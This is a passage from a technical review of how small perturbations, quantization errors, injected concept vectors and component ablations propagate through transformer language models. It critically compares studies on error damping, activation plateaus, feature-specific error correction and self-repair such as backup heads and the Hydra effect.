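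The drift ratio cannot separate cancellation between errors from growth in the hidden state's length, but the study also measures each effect separately. Over all 64 layers, cancellation offset 63% of the increase in squared relative drift that the added errors would otherwise have caused, and growth of the hidden state offset another 18%. When the researchers made each added error in blocks 17 to 48 perpendicular to the inherited error, without changing the added error's length, the final relative drift was 2.9 times as large.

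Training produces this opposition. A Qwen3-32B with random weights has almost the same rounding error in its weights, but its final relative drift was 6.7 times that of the trained model. In the random-weight model, opposition and state growth together offset only 0.09% of the increase. The averages for the trained model exclude 0.28% of token positions, where the opposition was too weak to keep the two models' states close together.

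Worst-case bounds don't account for this opposition. The bound in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) multiplies each early error by $1 + K$ for every later block, where $K$ is an upper limit on how strongly the block can respond. The bound therefore never decreases, even if every block opposes the error.

Damping can also be too weak to stop error from accumulating. *LoopQuant* (2026) examines the Ouro models, which run the same layers several times in one pass, after conventional methods rounded their weights and activations to 4 bits. Relative error accumulated over the repetitions, with periodic spikes, and in one case stayed above 1.2 for several layers. If the original and perturbed states have equal length, a relative error of 1.2 puts them about 74 degrees apart, so little of the original direction is left.

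### Rotating the state and rescaling it

Random noise is almost perpendicular to the hidden state, so it mainly changes the state's direction. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared such changes with changes in length. In Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, they either rotated each hidden state $h$ by an angle $\theta$ in a random direction or multiplied it by a factor $\alpha$. They chose both so that the state moved by the same distance $\delta$:

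$$\alpha = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{\|h\|}, \qquad \cos\theta = 1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|^2}.$$

For a state of length 20 and $\delta = 5$, this means multiplying by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotating by about 14 degrees.

By the last layer, the absolute distance from the undisturbed state had grown by a factor of 24.8 for rotations (from 5.0 to 123.8) and 7.8 for rescalings (from 5.0 to 38.9). The experiment disturbed the states again at every layer from 8 to 15, so these factors don't measure the growth of a single disturbance. Eight independent changes of length 5 would add up to a distance of about 14 without any amplification. At layer 15 the measured distances were 35.9 for rotations and 12.7 for rescalings, so the layers had clearly amplified the rotations but not the rescalings.

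After layer 15, with no further interventions, the two kinds of disturbance grew by similar factors, 3.4 for rotations and 3.1 for rescalings. A likely reason is that once a block adds its update to a rescaled state, the state differs from the undisturbed one in direction as well as length, and later blocks respond to the difference in direction.

Relative drift, the distance divided by the length of the state, may not have risen. For a state of length 20, it starts at 25%. It would still be 25% at a final distance of 123.8 if the state had grown to a length of about 495.

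Which disturbance did more damage to the output depended on the task. At $\delta = 1$, rotations raised the model's prediction loss by 0.368 and rescalings by 0.009. But at $\delta = 5$, rescalings cut accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotations, which produced the larger internal distance, only cut it to 87.9%.

The result for loss also held in OPT-1.3B but reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, where small rescalings did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization is the cause, since TinyLlama uses RMSNorm and the other models use LayerNorm. But both types discard the length of their input, so this difference alone does not explain the reversal.

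### From the first layer to the last

Jaca and colleagues disturbed a 28-layer reasoning model before its first layer by moving one token's input vector a small distance in many random directions. The absolute difference between runs grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and fell in the last layers. Phi-4-mini-instruct showed the same pattern.

They interpret the plateau as the stage where the model mixes information from the context, and the late fall as the stage where it settles on a next token. The experiment measures the size of the difference and does not test this interpretation. The output can still change even if the difference shrinks in the last layers, because a small remaining difference can matter if it lies in a direction that separates the two most likely next tokens.

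This profile fits the results for 1% noise in LLaMA-2-7B. Noise added early passes through the layers that amplify it most, whereas noise added halfway passes through only the plateau and the final contraction. The profile uses absolute distance, while the LLaMA-2-7B results use drift relative to the size of the hidden state. If the hidden state's norm grows from layer to layer, a plateau in absolute distance would appear as a fall in relative drift.

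### Injected concept vectors

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected vectors that represent concepts such as "origami" or "betrayal", rather than random noise, into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built each vector by subtracting the model's average activations on baseline or contrasting text from its activations on text about the concept, and scaled it to a chosen length.

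As the disturbed state passed through later layers, its cosine similarity to the undisturbed state returned toward 1. The component of the difference between the two states along the injected vector decayed roughly exponentially. Both measurements are compatible with a growing difference, so they do not establish Hahami and colleagues' conclusion that the network actively attenuates disturbances. For example, a vector of length 6 might enter perpendicular to a state of length 10. By the last layer, the state might have length 100 and the difference length 20, still perpendicular to the state but with only 2 units along the injected vector. Cosine similarity would have risen from 0.86 to 0.98 and the component along the injected vector would have fallen by two-thirds, even though the difference had more than tripled in length.

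The model's answers show that the injected signal survived in some form. The researchers injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time when the injection was at layer 2, but did no better than chance (10%) when it was at layer 11 or later.

In a version with five sentences, converting the intermediate states at the final token into next-token predictions gave an accuracy of 28% at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. The information needed to answer therefore built up at the final token over the same layers in which the original direction faded. Attention had copied information about the disturbance to another position, where it no longer had to be encoded along the injected vector.

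Hahami and colleagues attribute the failure of late injections partly to attenuation, but this explanation is weak because an early injection passes through more attenuating layers than a late one. They also argue that a late injection leaves too few layers for attention to carry the signal to the final token and for later layers to turn it into an answer, which fits the result better. Scaling may also contribute. The experiment used the same range of vector lengths at every layer, and hidden states grow with depth, so a late injection is smaller relative to the state.

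### Disturbances near the rounding limit

Computers store numbers with gaps between them, so there is a smallest disturbance that can have any effect. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied this limit in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B using 32-bit arithmetic. They moved the input vectors by a distance $\epsilon$ in a chosen direction $v$ and computed

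$$D(\epsilon, v) = \frac{\|f(x + \epsilon v) - f(x)\|}{\epsilon},$$

where $f$ gives the final hidden state before the output matrix. For a smooth function and a small enough $\epsilon$, this ratio would equal the stretch that the Jacobian predicts for that direction.

Researchers found three regimes. In the constant regime, the disturbance is so small that rounding erases it, and the final state is identical down to the last bit. In the chaotic regime, the disturbance survives, but rounding errors determine most of what happens next. In the signal-dominated regime, the disturbance is large enough for the response to depend on its direction, as the Jacobian predicts.

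For one prompt, the Jacobian stretched disturbances by a factor of 615 in the most sensitive direction and almost zero in the least sensitive. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, disturbances grew more in the more sensitive directions. At $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$, the differences between directions mostly vanished, and disturbances grew by very large factors even in directions that the Jacobian nearly erases. The largest disturbance that left the final state unchanged averaged about $9 \times 10^{-11}$ across 4,096 directions and hardly depended on how much the Jacobian stretched each direction.

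The enormous ratios in the chaotic regime come from dividing a small change by a much smaller one. Once a disturbance moves a single stored number to the next representable value, later operations round differently, and the final state shifts by an amount that depends little on $\epsilon$. If that shift is 0.0001 and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-10}$, the ratio is a million. In sweeps over many tiny steps, the median change from one step to the next was exactly zero, but rare jumps raised the average ratio to hundreds of thousands or millions.

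Such a shift seldom changes the next token. In these tests the top two logits were on average between 0.5 and 1 apart, and a shift of this size is normally far too small to close that gap. When the researchers constructed inputs at which the top two tokens were almost tied, steps of $10^{-10}$ did change which token ranked first, and about 16% of neighboring points on their grid gave different tokens.

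Rounding errors obscure the model's smooth response but don't remove it. In the most sensitive direction, a single measurement gave a ratio above 900, well over the Jacobian's 615. Averaging 100 measurements with tiny added noise brought it down to about 600. The lower the precision, the larger the disturbances at which the same regimes occur. The constant regime is therefore a property of the number format, unlike the output plateaus that some researchers attribute to what the network has learned.

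### Comparing the experiments

| Study and model | Disturbance | Where it enters | Yardstick | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B | Random noise, 1% of the state | One layer | Relative drift | Grows from early layers, shrinks from middle and late ones |
| Jing and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B | Random noise, 0.01% of the state | Layer 1, 12 or 24 | Relative drift | Grows from all three |
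| Jaca and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Small random displacement of one token | Before the first layer | Absolute distance | Rises, levels off, falls in the last layers |
| Vardhan and Teja, Pythia-410M | Rotation or rescaling, about 20–30% of the state | Every layer from 8 to 15 | Absolute distance | Grows 24.8 times (rotation) or 7.8 times (rescaling), including repeated injections |
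| Hahami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Concept vector | An early layer | Cosine similarity; component along the vector | Similarity recovers, component decays |
| Islam and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Displacement of about $10^{-10}$ | Before the first layer | Change in final state divided by displacement | Vanishes, or gives a huge ratio in any direction |
| Islam and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Displacement of 0.1 | Before the first layer | Change in final state divided by displacement | Growth depends on direction |
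| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Rounding of weights to 3 bits | Every layer | Squared relative drift | Small models amplify inherited error, larger ones preserve or slightly damp it |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Rounding of weights to 4 bits | Every layer | Relative drift | Total grows slowly because blocks oppose inherited error |

Several of the apparent conflicts arise because the studies use different measures. The growth in Pythia and the recovery in Llama-3.1-8B could both occur in the same network, because absolute distance can rise while cosine similarity recovers. Repeated injection explains much of the remaining difference between these two results. The slow rise of total error in compressed models is also compatible with a network absorbing 1% noise injected at a single layer.

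The results for very small noise are harder to reconcile. With 0.01% noise, Jing and colleagues found that relative drift rose all the way to the last layer, even when they injected the noise at layer 1. Jaca and colleagues also made a small disturbance at the start of the network, but found that absolute distance fell in the last layers. Both results could hold in the same network only if the hidden state shrank even faster than this distance in those layers, but Jing and colleagues describe hidden states that grow with depth. The two studies used different models, which may explain the conflict.

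Studies also disagree about whether a disturbance's size affects its growth at all in this range. In the middle layers of Jaca and colleagues' model, the difference between runs was almost exactly proportional to the initial disturbance. If their fitted exponent of 0.993 held over a hundredfold range of sizes, growth factors at the two ends would differ by only about 3%. Jing and colleagues found that disturbances grew at one end of such a range and were absorbed at the other.

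Rounding could account for at least part of this difference. Jing and colleagues report using 16-bit arithmetic, in which neighboring numbers are about 0.05% to 0.1% apart. For an entry of typical size, noise of 0.01% is well below that gap. Suppose the layers shrink every disturbance to a fraction $a$ of its relative size, while differences in rounding add an unrelated drift $f$ by the last layer. For injected noise of relative size $\eta$, the measured drift ratio is

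$$r = \sqrt{a^2 + (f/\eta)^2}.$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $f = 0.05\%$, the ratio is 0.60 for 1% noise, 0.78 for 0.1% noise and 5.0 for 0.01% noise. The network in this example absorbs noise of every size, but the measured ratio at the smallest size looks like fivefold growth.

Jing and colleagues argue that the smooth transition between growth and absorption rules out a numerical artifact, but the transition in this example is smooth too. However, the value of $f$ is an assumption, and rounding could cause much less drift in LLaMA-2-7B. Repeating the experiment in 32-bit arithmetic would show whether the growth of small noise comes from the network or from the number format.

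## Stable regions: does the network correct small errors?

A trained network may have a reason to absorb small disturbances, because its own computation could produce them. The argument starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that the network represents as a direction in activation space. If feature $k$ has the unit direction $\phi_k$ and is either on ($f_k = 1$) or off ($f_k = 0$), the activation is

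$$a = \sum_k f_k\,\phi_k.$$

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The price of using them is interference. Reading feature $k$ with a dot product gives

$$\phi_k\cdot a = f_k + \sum_{j\neq k} f_j\,(\phi_k\cdot\phi_j),$$

where the sum is noise from the other active features. Two random directions in this space typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in size, so with 100 features on, the noise is about 0.16. That is small enough to tell 0 from 1, provided that few features are on at once.

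When a layer computes new features from these readings, the noise carries over into its results, and the next layer adds more. If every layer added an independent error of 0.16, the total error after ten layers would reach 0.5, halfway between off and on. A step that moves readings near 0 back to 0 and readings near 1 back to 1 would stop the buildup.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs networks that work this way. One layer computes the logical AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron activates when at least two features in a random subset are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features in a pair gives that pair's AND, up to a small error. For deep circuits, the construction adds layers that correct these errors, which lets networks of width $d$ emulate circuits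 of width roughly $d^{1.5}$ at any polynomial depth.

Adler and Shavit (2024) write in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that an earlier construction was limited to a single layer because error accumulated. Their own construction removes the error, so layers can be stacked. They also prove that $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features, although they could represent exponentially many.

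These proofs concern idealized networks with on–off features. Unless trained transformers compute in a similar way, the proofs give no reason to expect them to correct errors.

### Plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT-2

*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) derives two predictions from this theory. A disturbance in a random direction changes thousands of features slightly, so correction should remove it, and the output should barely change until the disturbance is large. A disturbance concentrated in a few features should cross the correction threshold at a smaller size.

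To test the first prediction, Heimersheim ran GPT-2 small on ten-token texts and rotated the residual stream at the last token, near the start of the network, toward random directions. When the rotation started from a real activation, the KL divergence at the output barely changed until about 40 degrees. The divergence rose immediately when the starting point was instead drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. The flat stretch around a real activation is an activation plateau. A 40-degree rotation moves the state by 68% of its length, far more than the noise in the single-layer experiments, where the larger noise in LLaMA-2-7B moved it by 1%.

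For the second prediction, Heimersheim used the direction from one real activation to another as a stand-in for a small set of features. Moving in that direction changed the output sooner than moving toward a generated activation. But in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) point out that moving from a base activation toward any target also removes part of the base. So they instead used differences between two activations unrelated to the base. Averaged over about 2 million tokens, differences between real activations then had almost the same effect as differences between generated ones. Heimersheim added a note to the original post that the choice of baseline may largely explain the earlier result.

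Generated directions with realistic covariance still changed the output more than isotropic ones, which favor no direction, so the network is more sensitive along directions in which its activations normally vary. The noise that Jing and colleagues injected into LLaMA-2-7B was isotropic, so their results may overstate how well the network absorbs more realistic errors.

### From one activation to another

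Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, followed up on the plateaus by moving in small steps between the activations of two prompts. They took the last-token states $A$ and $B$ after the first layer, replaced $A$ with $A + \alpha(B-A)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the last layer's state moved from its value at $A$. They divided this distance by its value at $\alpha = 1$.

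For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the curve was flat, then jumped, then was flat again. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first two prompts lie in different stable regions and the second two lie in the same one.

Inside the supposed stable region, the final state moved in proportion to the disturbance, with no flat part, so "stable" can't mean here that the final state didn't move. Because of the division, the curve always ends at 1, so it doesn't show how far the final state moved in absolute terms.

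On 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the jumps were steeper in larger models of the OLMo and Qwen2 families (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). They also became steeper during training, starting from nearly straight lines in randomly initialized OLMo models. This steepening leveled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. Similar regions appeared in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma.

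The contrast with untrained models matters because some flatness exists without training. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) defines a plateau as the connected set of points around an activation whose outputs stay within a chosen distance of the original output. Any continuous network has such a set around every activation, even before training. Evidence that flatness is learned therefore has to come from the shape of the curve or from a comparison between starting points.

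### Activations built from autoencoder latents

If each feature had its own correction threshold, any activation made of a few features should sit on a plateau. One way to build such activations is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers often treat these directions, called latents, as candidate features.

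Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, replaced each active latent in real activations with another that fires about as often, keeping the strength the same. A second version also matched how closely the latents align with the strongest one. They then moved from each starting point toward a random activation and measured how far they could go before the last layer's state had moved by 20 units.

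Real activations tolerated the largest disturbances. The structured synthetic activations tolerated about as much as random points, and the simpler ones tolerated less. Autoencoder reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus, so reconstruction error cannot explain why the synthetic activations did poorly. Plateaus seem to surround combinations that the network produces, and a sparse sum of latents is not enough to create one. Either the latents represent the network's features poorly or the simple model of independent thresholds is wrong.

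The structured activations behaved more like real ones when used as targets. The last layer's response rose most steeply after a displacement of 21.7 units toward structured activations, compared with 20.6 toward real activations and 26.2 toward random points. But each path again led away from the base activation, so Lee and Heimersheim's objection also applies here.

The autoencoder's reconstruction errors are also perturbations. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point the same distance away, and called the errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this, but found that most of the gap came from comparing the errors with isotropic noise. At layer 6, random perturbations with realistic covariance changed the predictions about as much as the reconstruction errors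 did, though the match varied considerably between layers.

Sparse autoencoders' reconstruction errors are partly systematic, even if their average effect on the output is similar to that of random errors. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm.

### Pure and mixed directions

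*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) compares candidate feature directions with mixtures of those directions. If error correction preserves features, the network should respond more readily to a perturbation along one feature than to a perturbation of the same length split between two.

Their main pure directions are contrastive. For gender, they subtracted the average activation on prompts such as "She ran home" from the average on matched prompts such as "He ran home". They built 33 of these directions, each from at least 30 prompt pairs: 14 for concepts such as wealth and tense, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. They kept the 318 pairs of directions that overlapped little.

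For each pair, they removed the part of both directions that is parallel to the activation, made the two perpendicular to each other, and mixed them:

$$\hat d(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\,\hat d_1 + \sin\varphi\,\hat d_2.$$

At $\varphi = 0°$ and $90°$ this gives the pure directions, and at $45°$ an even mixture. They then rotated the activation $a$ toward the result by an angle $\alpha$, keeping its length fixed:

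$$a(\alpha,\varphi) = \cos\alpha\; a + \sin\alpha\,\|a\|\,\hat d(\varphi).$$

The main experiments applied this rotation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of 30 five-token prompts. The response was the median distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest $\alpha$ at which the response crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the smaller of the maximum responses to the two pure directions.

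If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the breaking angles of the pure directions, the model for the mixtures is

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1,$$

and the researchers fit the exponent $p$ to the measured angles. With $p = 2$, splitting a disturbance evenly between two equally sensitive directions makes no difference. As $p$ grows, the response depends more and more on the larger of the two parts, until each direction has a separate threshold. An even mixture then has to be 41% longer than a pure disturbance to break the plateau.

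With an exponent of 2, the response depends on a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the space has dimensions. The response therefore cannot be stronger for each of the much larger set of features that superposition requires than for their mixtures. The product of Jacobians has the same limit, because it gives a linear response, whose squared length is also a quadratic form in the disturbance. A network therefore needs nonlinearity to respond more strongly to that many features than to their mixtures.

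| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO (found by maximizing the effect on later layers) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Average differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variance) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

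The randomly paired differences are the most demanding control because they are built the same way as the contrastive directions and inherit the covariance of real activations, but have no shared concept. When the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions toward random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The contrastive result also held with cosine distance and KL divergence, at other layers and in five other models, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63. The replication in other models is useful because Gemma was the exception in Janiak and colleagues' experiments.

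However, the effect is small. At the contrastive median of 2.30, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a displacement about 5% longer than a pure direction.

A quadratic response could produce the same delay in a single pair if the responses to the two directions partly cancel. A cosine of −0.09 between them would be enough. But the sign of most contrasts is arbitrary (rich minus poor or poor minus rich), so if the responses cancel in some pairs, they should reinforce each other in others. This would spread the exponents out without moving their median far from 2. Reversing one direction in each pair would test this directly, because cancellation would turn into reinforcement while a true preference for pure directions would remain.

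Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that the real exponent is higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the network's features. They tested the method on a two-layer network that removes noise from inputs with known features. True feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. However, this network's activation function, $\tanh^3$, has noise suppression built in and turns an input of 0.16 into 0.004. The results show that the method can detect such a mechanism, but give little evidence of how strong one is in a language model.

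A direction with a high exponent $p$ is also not necessarily a feature. In preliminary searches for directions that maximize $p$, the researchers found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### From a flat output to active correction

Correction, in the sense that the theory needs, means that later layers cancel the disturbance. A flat output can arise in other ways.

One possible explanation is that KL divergence is insensitive to disturbances when the model's prediction is confident. Suppose a disturbance lowers the gap between two candidate tokens by 2 logits. If the gap was 10, the KL divergence is about 0.0002. If it was 1, the KL divergence is 0.46, over 2,000 times as much. A confident prediction therefore looks stable under KL even when no layer has removed the disturbance. Giglemiani and colleagues saw a flat stretch and a jump in KL even when they disturbed the state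 just before the output matrix, where no layers remained to correct anything. If generated activations lead to less confident predictions than real ones, this could also explain part of the original contrast in GPT-2.

It can't explain the whole effect, since real activations also tolerated larger disturbances when the researchers measured distance in the last layer. But by that measure, the curve was a sloping line before the jump, so the disturbance still reached the last layer in proportion to its size.

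Dividing the size of a disturbance by the distance between two prompts' states can also hide growth. Suppose two states start 10 units apart and end 200 apart, while a disturbance near one of them grows from 2 units to 6. The disturbance has tripled, but its share of the distance has fallen from 20% to 3%, and the curve looks flat.

Saturation is harder to distinguish from correction. A neuron whose input is far below its threshold outputs almost nothing, so a small change in its input has almost no effect on its output. The perturbation then stays in the residual stream at its original length.

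Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. Plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper with each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Holding attention outputs at their average over the interpolation barely changed the curves, while doing the same to MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus. The MLP Jacobians had small norms on the plateaus and large ones at the boundaries.

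Those small norms are at least as consistent with saturation as with correction, because an MLP that hardly responds to a disturbance cannot cancel it. But the norm combines all input directions, so the MLP could still cancel disturbances along a few of them.

Normalization could contribute to plateaus by reducing a disturbance's share of each block's input as the state grows. It could also sharpen the boundaries between them, because it amplifies disturbances to short states, and the midpoint of a straight line between two perpendicular states of equal length is only 71% as long as either. Shinkle and Heimersheim avoided this shortening by rescaling the interpolated states. They also repeated the experiment in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm and got almost identical curves. Plateaus therefore do not require LayerNorm, but the model was originally trained with it, and other parts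 may have taken over its role during the fine-tuning that removed it.

Measurements inside the residual stream could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Expected result on a plateau |
|---|---|
| Active correction | Blocks respond against the disturbance, and its absolute length falls |
| Saturation | Blocks hardly respond, and the disturbance keeps its length |
| Normalization | Plateaus weaken when the experimenter holds each normalization factor at its undisturbed value |
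| Insensitive yardstick | Logits change in proportion to the disturbance while KL stays flat, and the flatness disappears on prompts with two nearly tied tokens |

To correct an error, a block must respond in a direction that opposes it. Chen and colleagues found this opposition when they studied rounding errors in Qwen3-32B, but the plateau experiments report only distances and Jacobian norms, not the direction of each block's response.

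The exponents, which are above 2 for contrastive directions and about 2 for the controls, narrow the possible explanations somewhat. Neither normalization nor KL would produce this difference by itself, because normalization responds equally to all perturbations of the same length that are perpendicular to the state, and KL is approximately quadratic in small logit changes. Saturation could produce it if individual neurons stay inactive until one feature changes enough to activate them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add the possibility that real activations lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface and that later layers push perturbed states back toward it without treating individual features separately. That would still be a form of correction, and it would fit the finding that arbitrary combinations of latents lack plateaus.

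## Removing a component: how much later layers compensate

If removing a component changes the output by less than the component's direct effect, later computation must have made up the difference. The direct effect gives ablation experiments a baseline for measuring compensation that noise-injection experiments lack.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed such a shortfall while checking their explanation of how a model does one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In this task, the model completes a sentence that contains two names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should predict "Mary", the name that appears only once. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit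 of the wrong one. The average score was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

They traced most of this performance to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to reduce attention from the last position to "John". Three name mover heads near the end of the network then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the residual stream, which raises its logit.

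Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any copies. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which removes information about the names but keeps information about the grammar. The score fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 logits.

They then searched the ablated model for heads that affected the logits directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name mover heads". In the intact model, four of these heads resemble the name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and two copy the subject, "John".

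Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured on their own prompts how much backup heads compensate when the name movers are ablated. Ablating the name movers lowered the score from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so testing each group alone underestimates how much each matters.

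To test whether the rise in the backups' contribution protected the answer, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again, but held the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The score fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution had risen. This suggests that other parts of the model made up some of this second loss.

The response also depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues ranked every head by how much more its own ablation matters once the name movers are gone. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. They repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to roughly match the name movers in depth, in the damage caused by ablating them and in how much that moved the output. The figure dropped to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

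*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a vision model that combines attention with another type of layer. Its controls disturb the model by the same amount as removing a block, but in a way unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on what the missing block computed, not on the size of the disturbance. Absorption of random noise cannot depend on what a block computed, so the two effects may have different causes.

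### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network at each step and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, though it may still strengthen the effect in GPT-2.

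Their experiment used 1,209 prompts whose completion is a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its output on another prompt, and averaged the results over 15 such replacements. They then compared each later layer's direct effect on the model's top token with and without the replacement.

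"The Hydra Effect" gives examples in which ablating one attention layer made a slightly later one contribute more to the top token, while the other attention layers barely changed. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP layers, which lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues add up the changes in direct effect. If $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP in layer $l$, the compensation for ablating the attention in layer $k$ is

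$$\mathrm{CE}_k = \sum_{l>k}\Delta\mathrm{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l\geq k}\Delta\mathrm{DE}(m^l).$$

The second sum starts at $k$ because the MLP in the same layer comes after the attention. Suppose the ablated attention layer had added 2.0 to the top token's logit. If, after the ablation, a later attention layer adds 1.3 instead of 0.5 and the late MLPs subtract 0.4 instead of 1.0, compensation is $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$. The top token's logit then falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0.

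That example matches the typical result in the middle of the network, where the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. For every attention layer past the thirteenth, compensation rose by less than one logit for each logit of direct effect, so it was incomplete on average. Direct effect predicted compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. This percentage measures how predictable the response was, not how large it was, so a model that always restored exactly a tenth of the loss would score 100%.

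After ablations at layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs suppressing the top token less. After ablations in earlier layers, changes in attention made up a much larger share. Direct effect and compensation were only loosely related in the earliest and latest layers. Ablating early layers changes the output a lot because later layers depend on what they compute, but early layers have almost no direct effect to restore. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

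### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a large intervention, and prompts about facts or names are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where both changes refer to the logit of the correct next token. For a head that contributes 0.5 and whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, this gives $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

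Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. They did this over a million tokens of the Pile, the model's training data. For many heads, the logit fell on average by less than the head's direct effect. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they also averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. Many later-layer heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair on these tokens.

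The repair was seldom complete, and it varied widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. For the same head, repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's original direct effect on another. When it was larger, ablating a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects, but their size had no clear relation to the damage from ablating it.

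For a head that supports the correct token, the formula gives a negative value when the damage grows downstream because later components that relied on the head do worse. Self-repair is thus a net figure, so if some later components restore 0.4 logits and others lose 0.1, the formula gives 0.3.

### Repair by normalization

Some of the heads whose removal seemed to be compensated for were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. This model runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so no other head or MLP reads the output of a last-layer head. Only the final normalization could explain why removing these heads changed the model's output less than expected.

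Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $w$ the output direction of the correct token and $S$ the normalization factor, so that the logit is $r\cdot w/S$. Ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta H$ and the factor to $S'$. The direct effect uses the old factor, $\Delta\mathrm{DE} = \Delta H\cdot w/S$, so the new logit is

$$\frac{(r+\Delta H)\cdot w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE}\right).$$

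Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's result:

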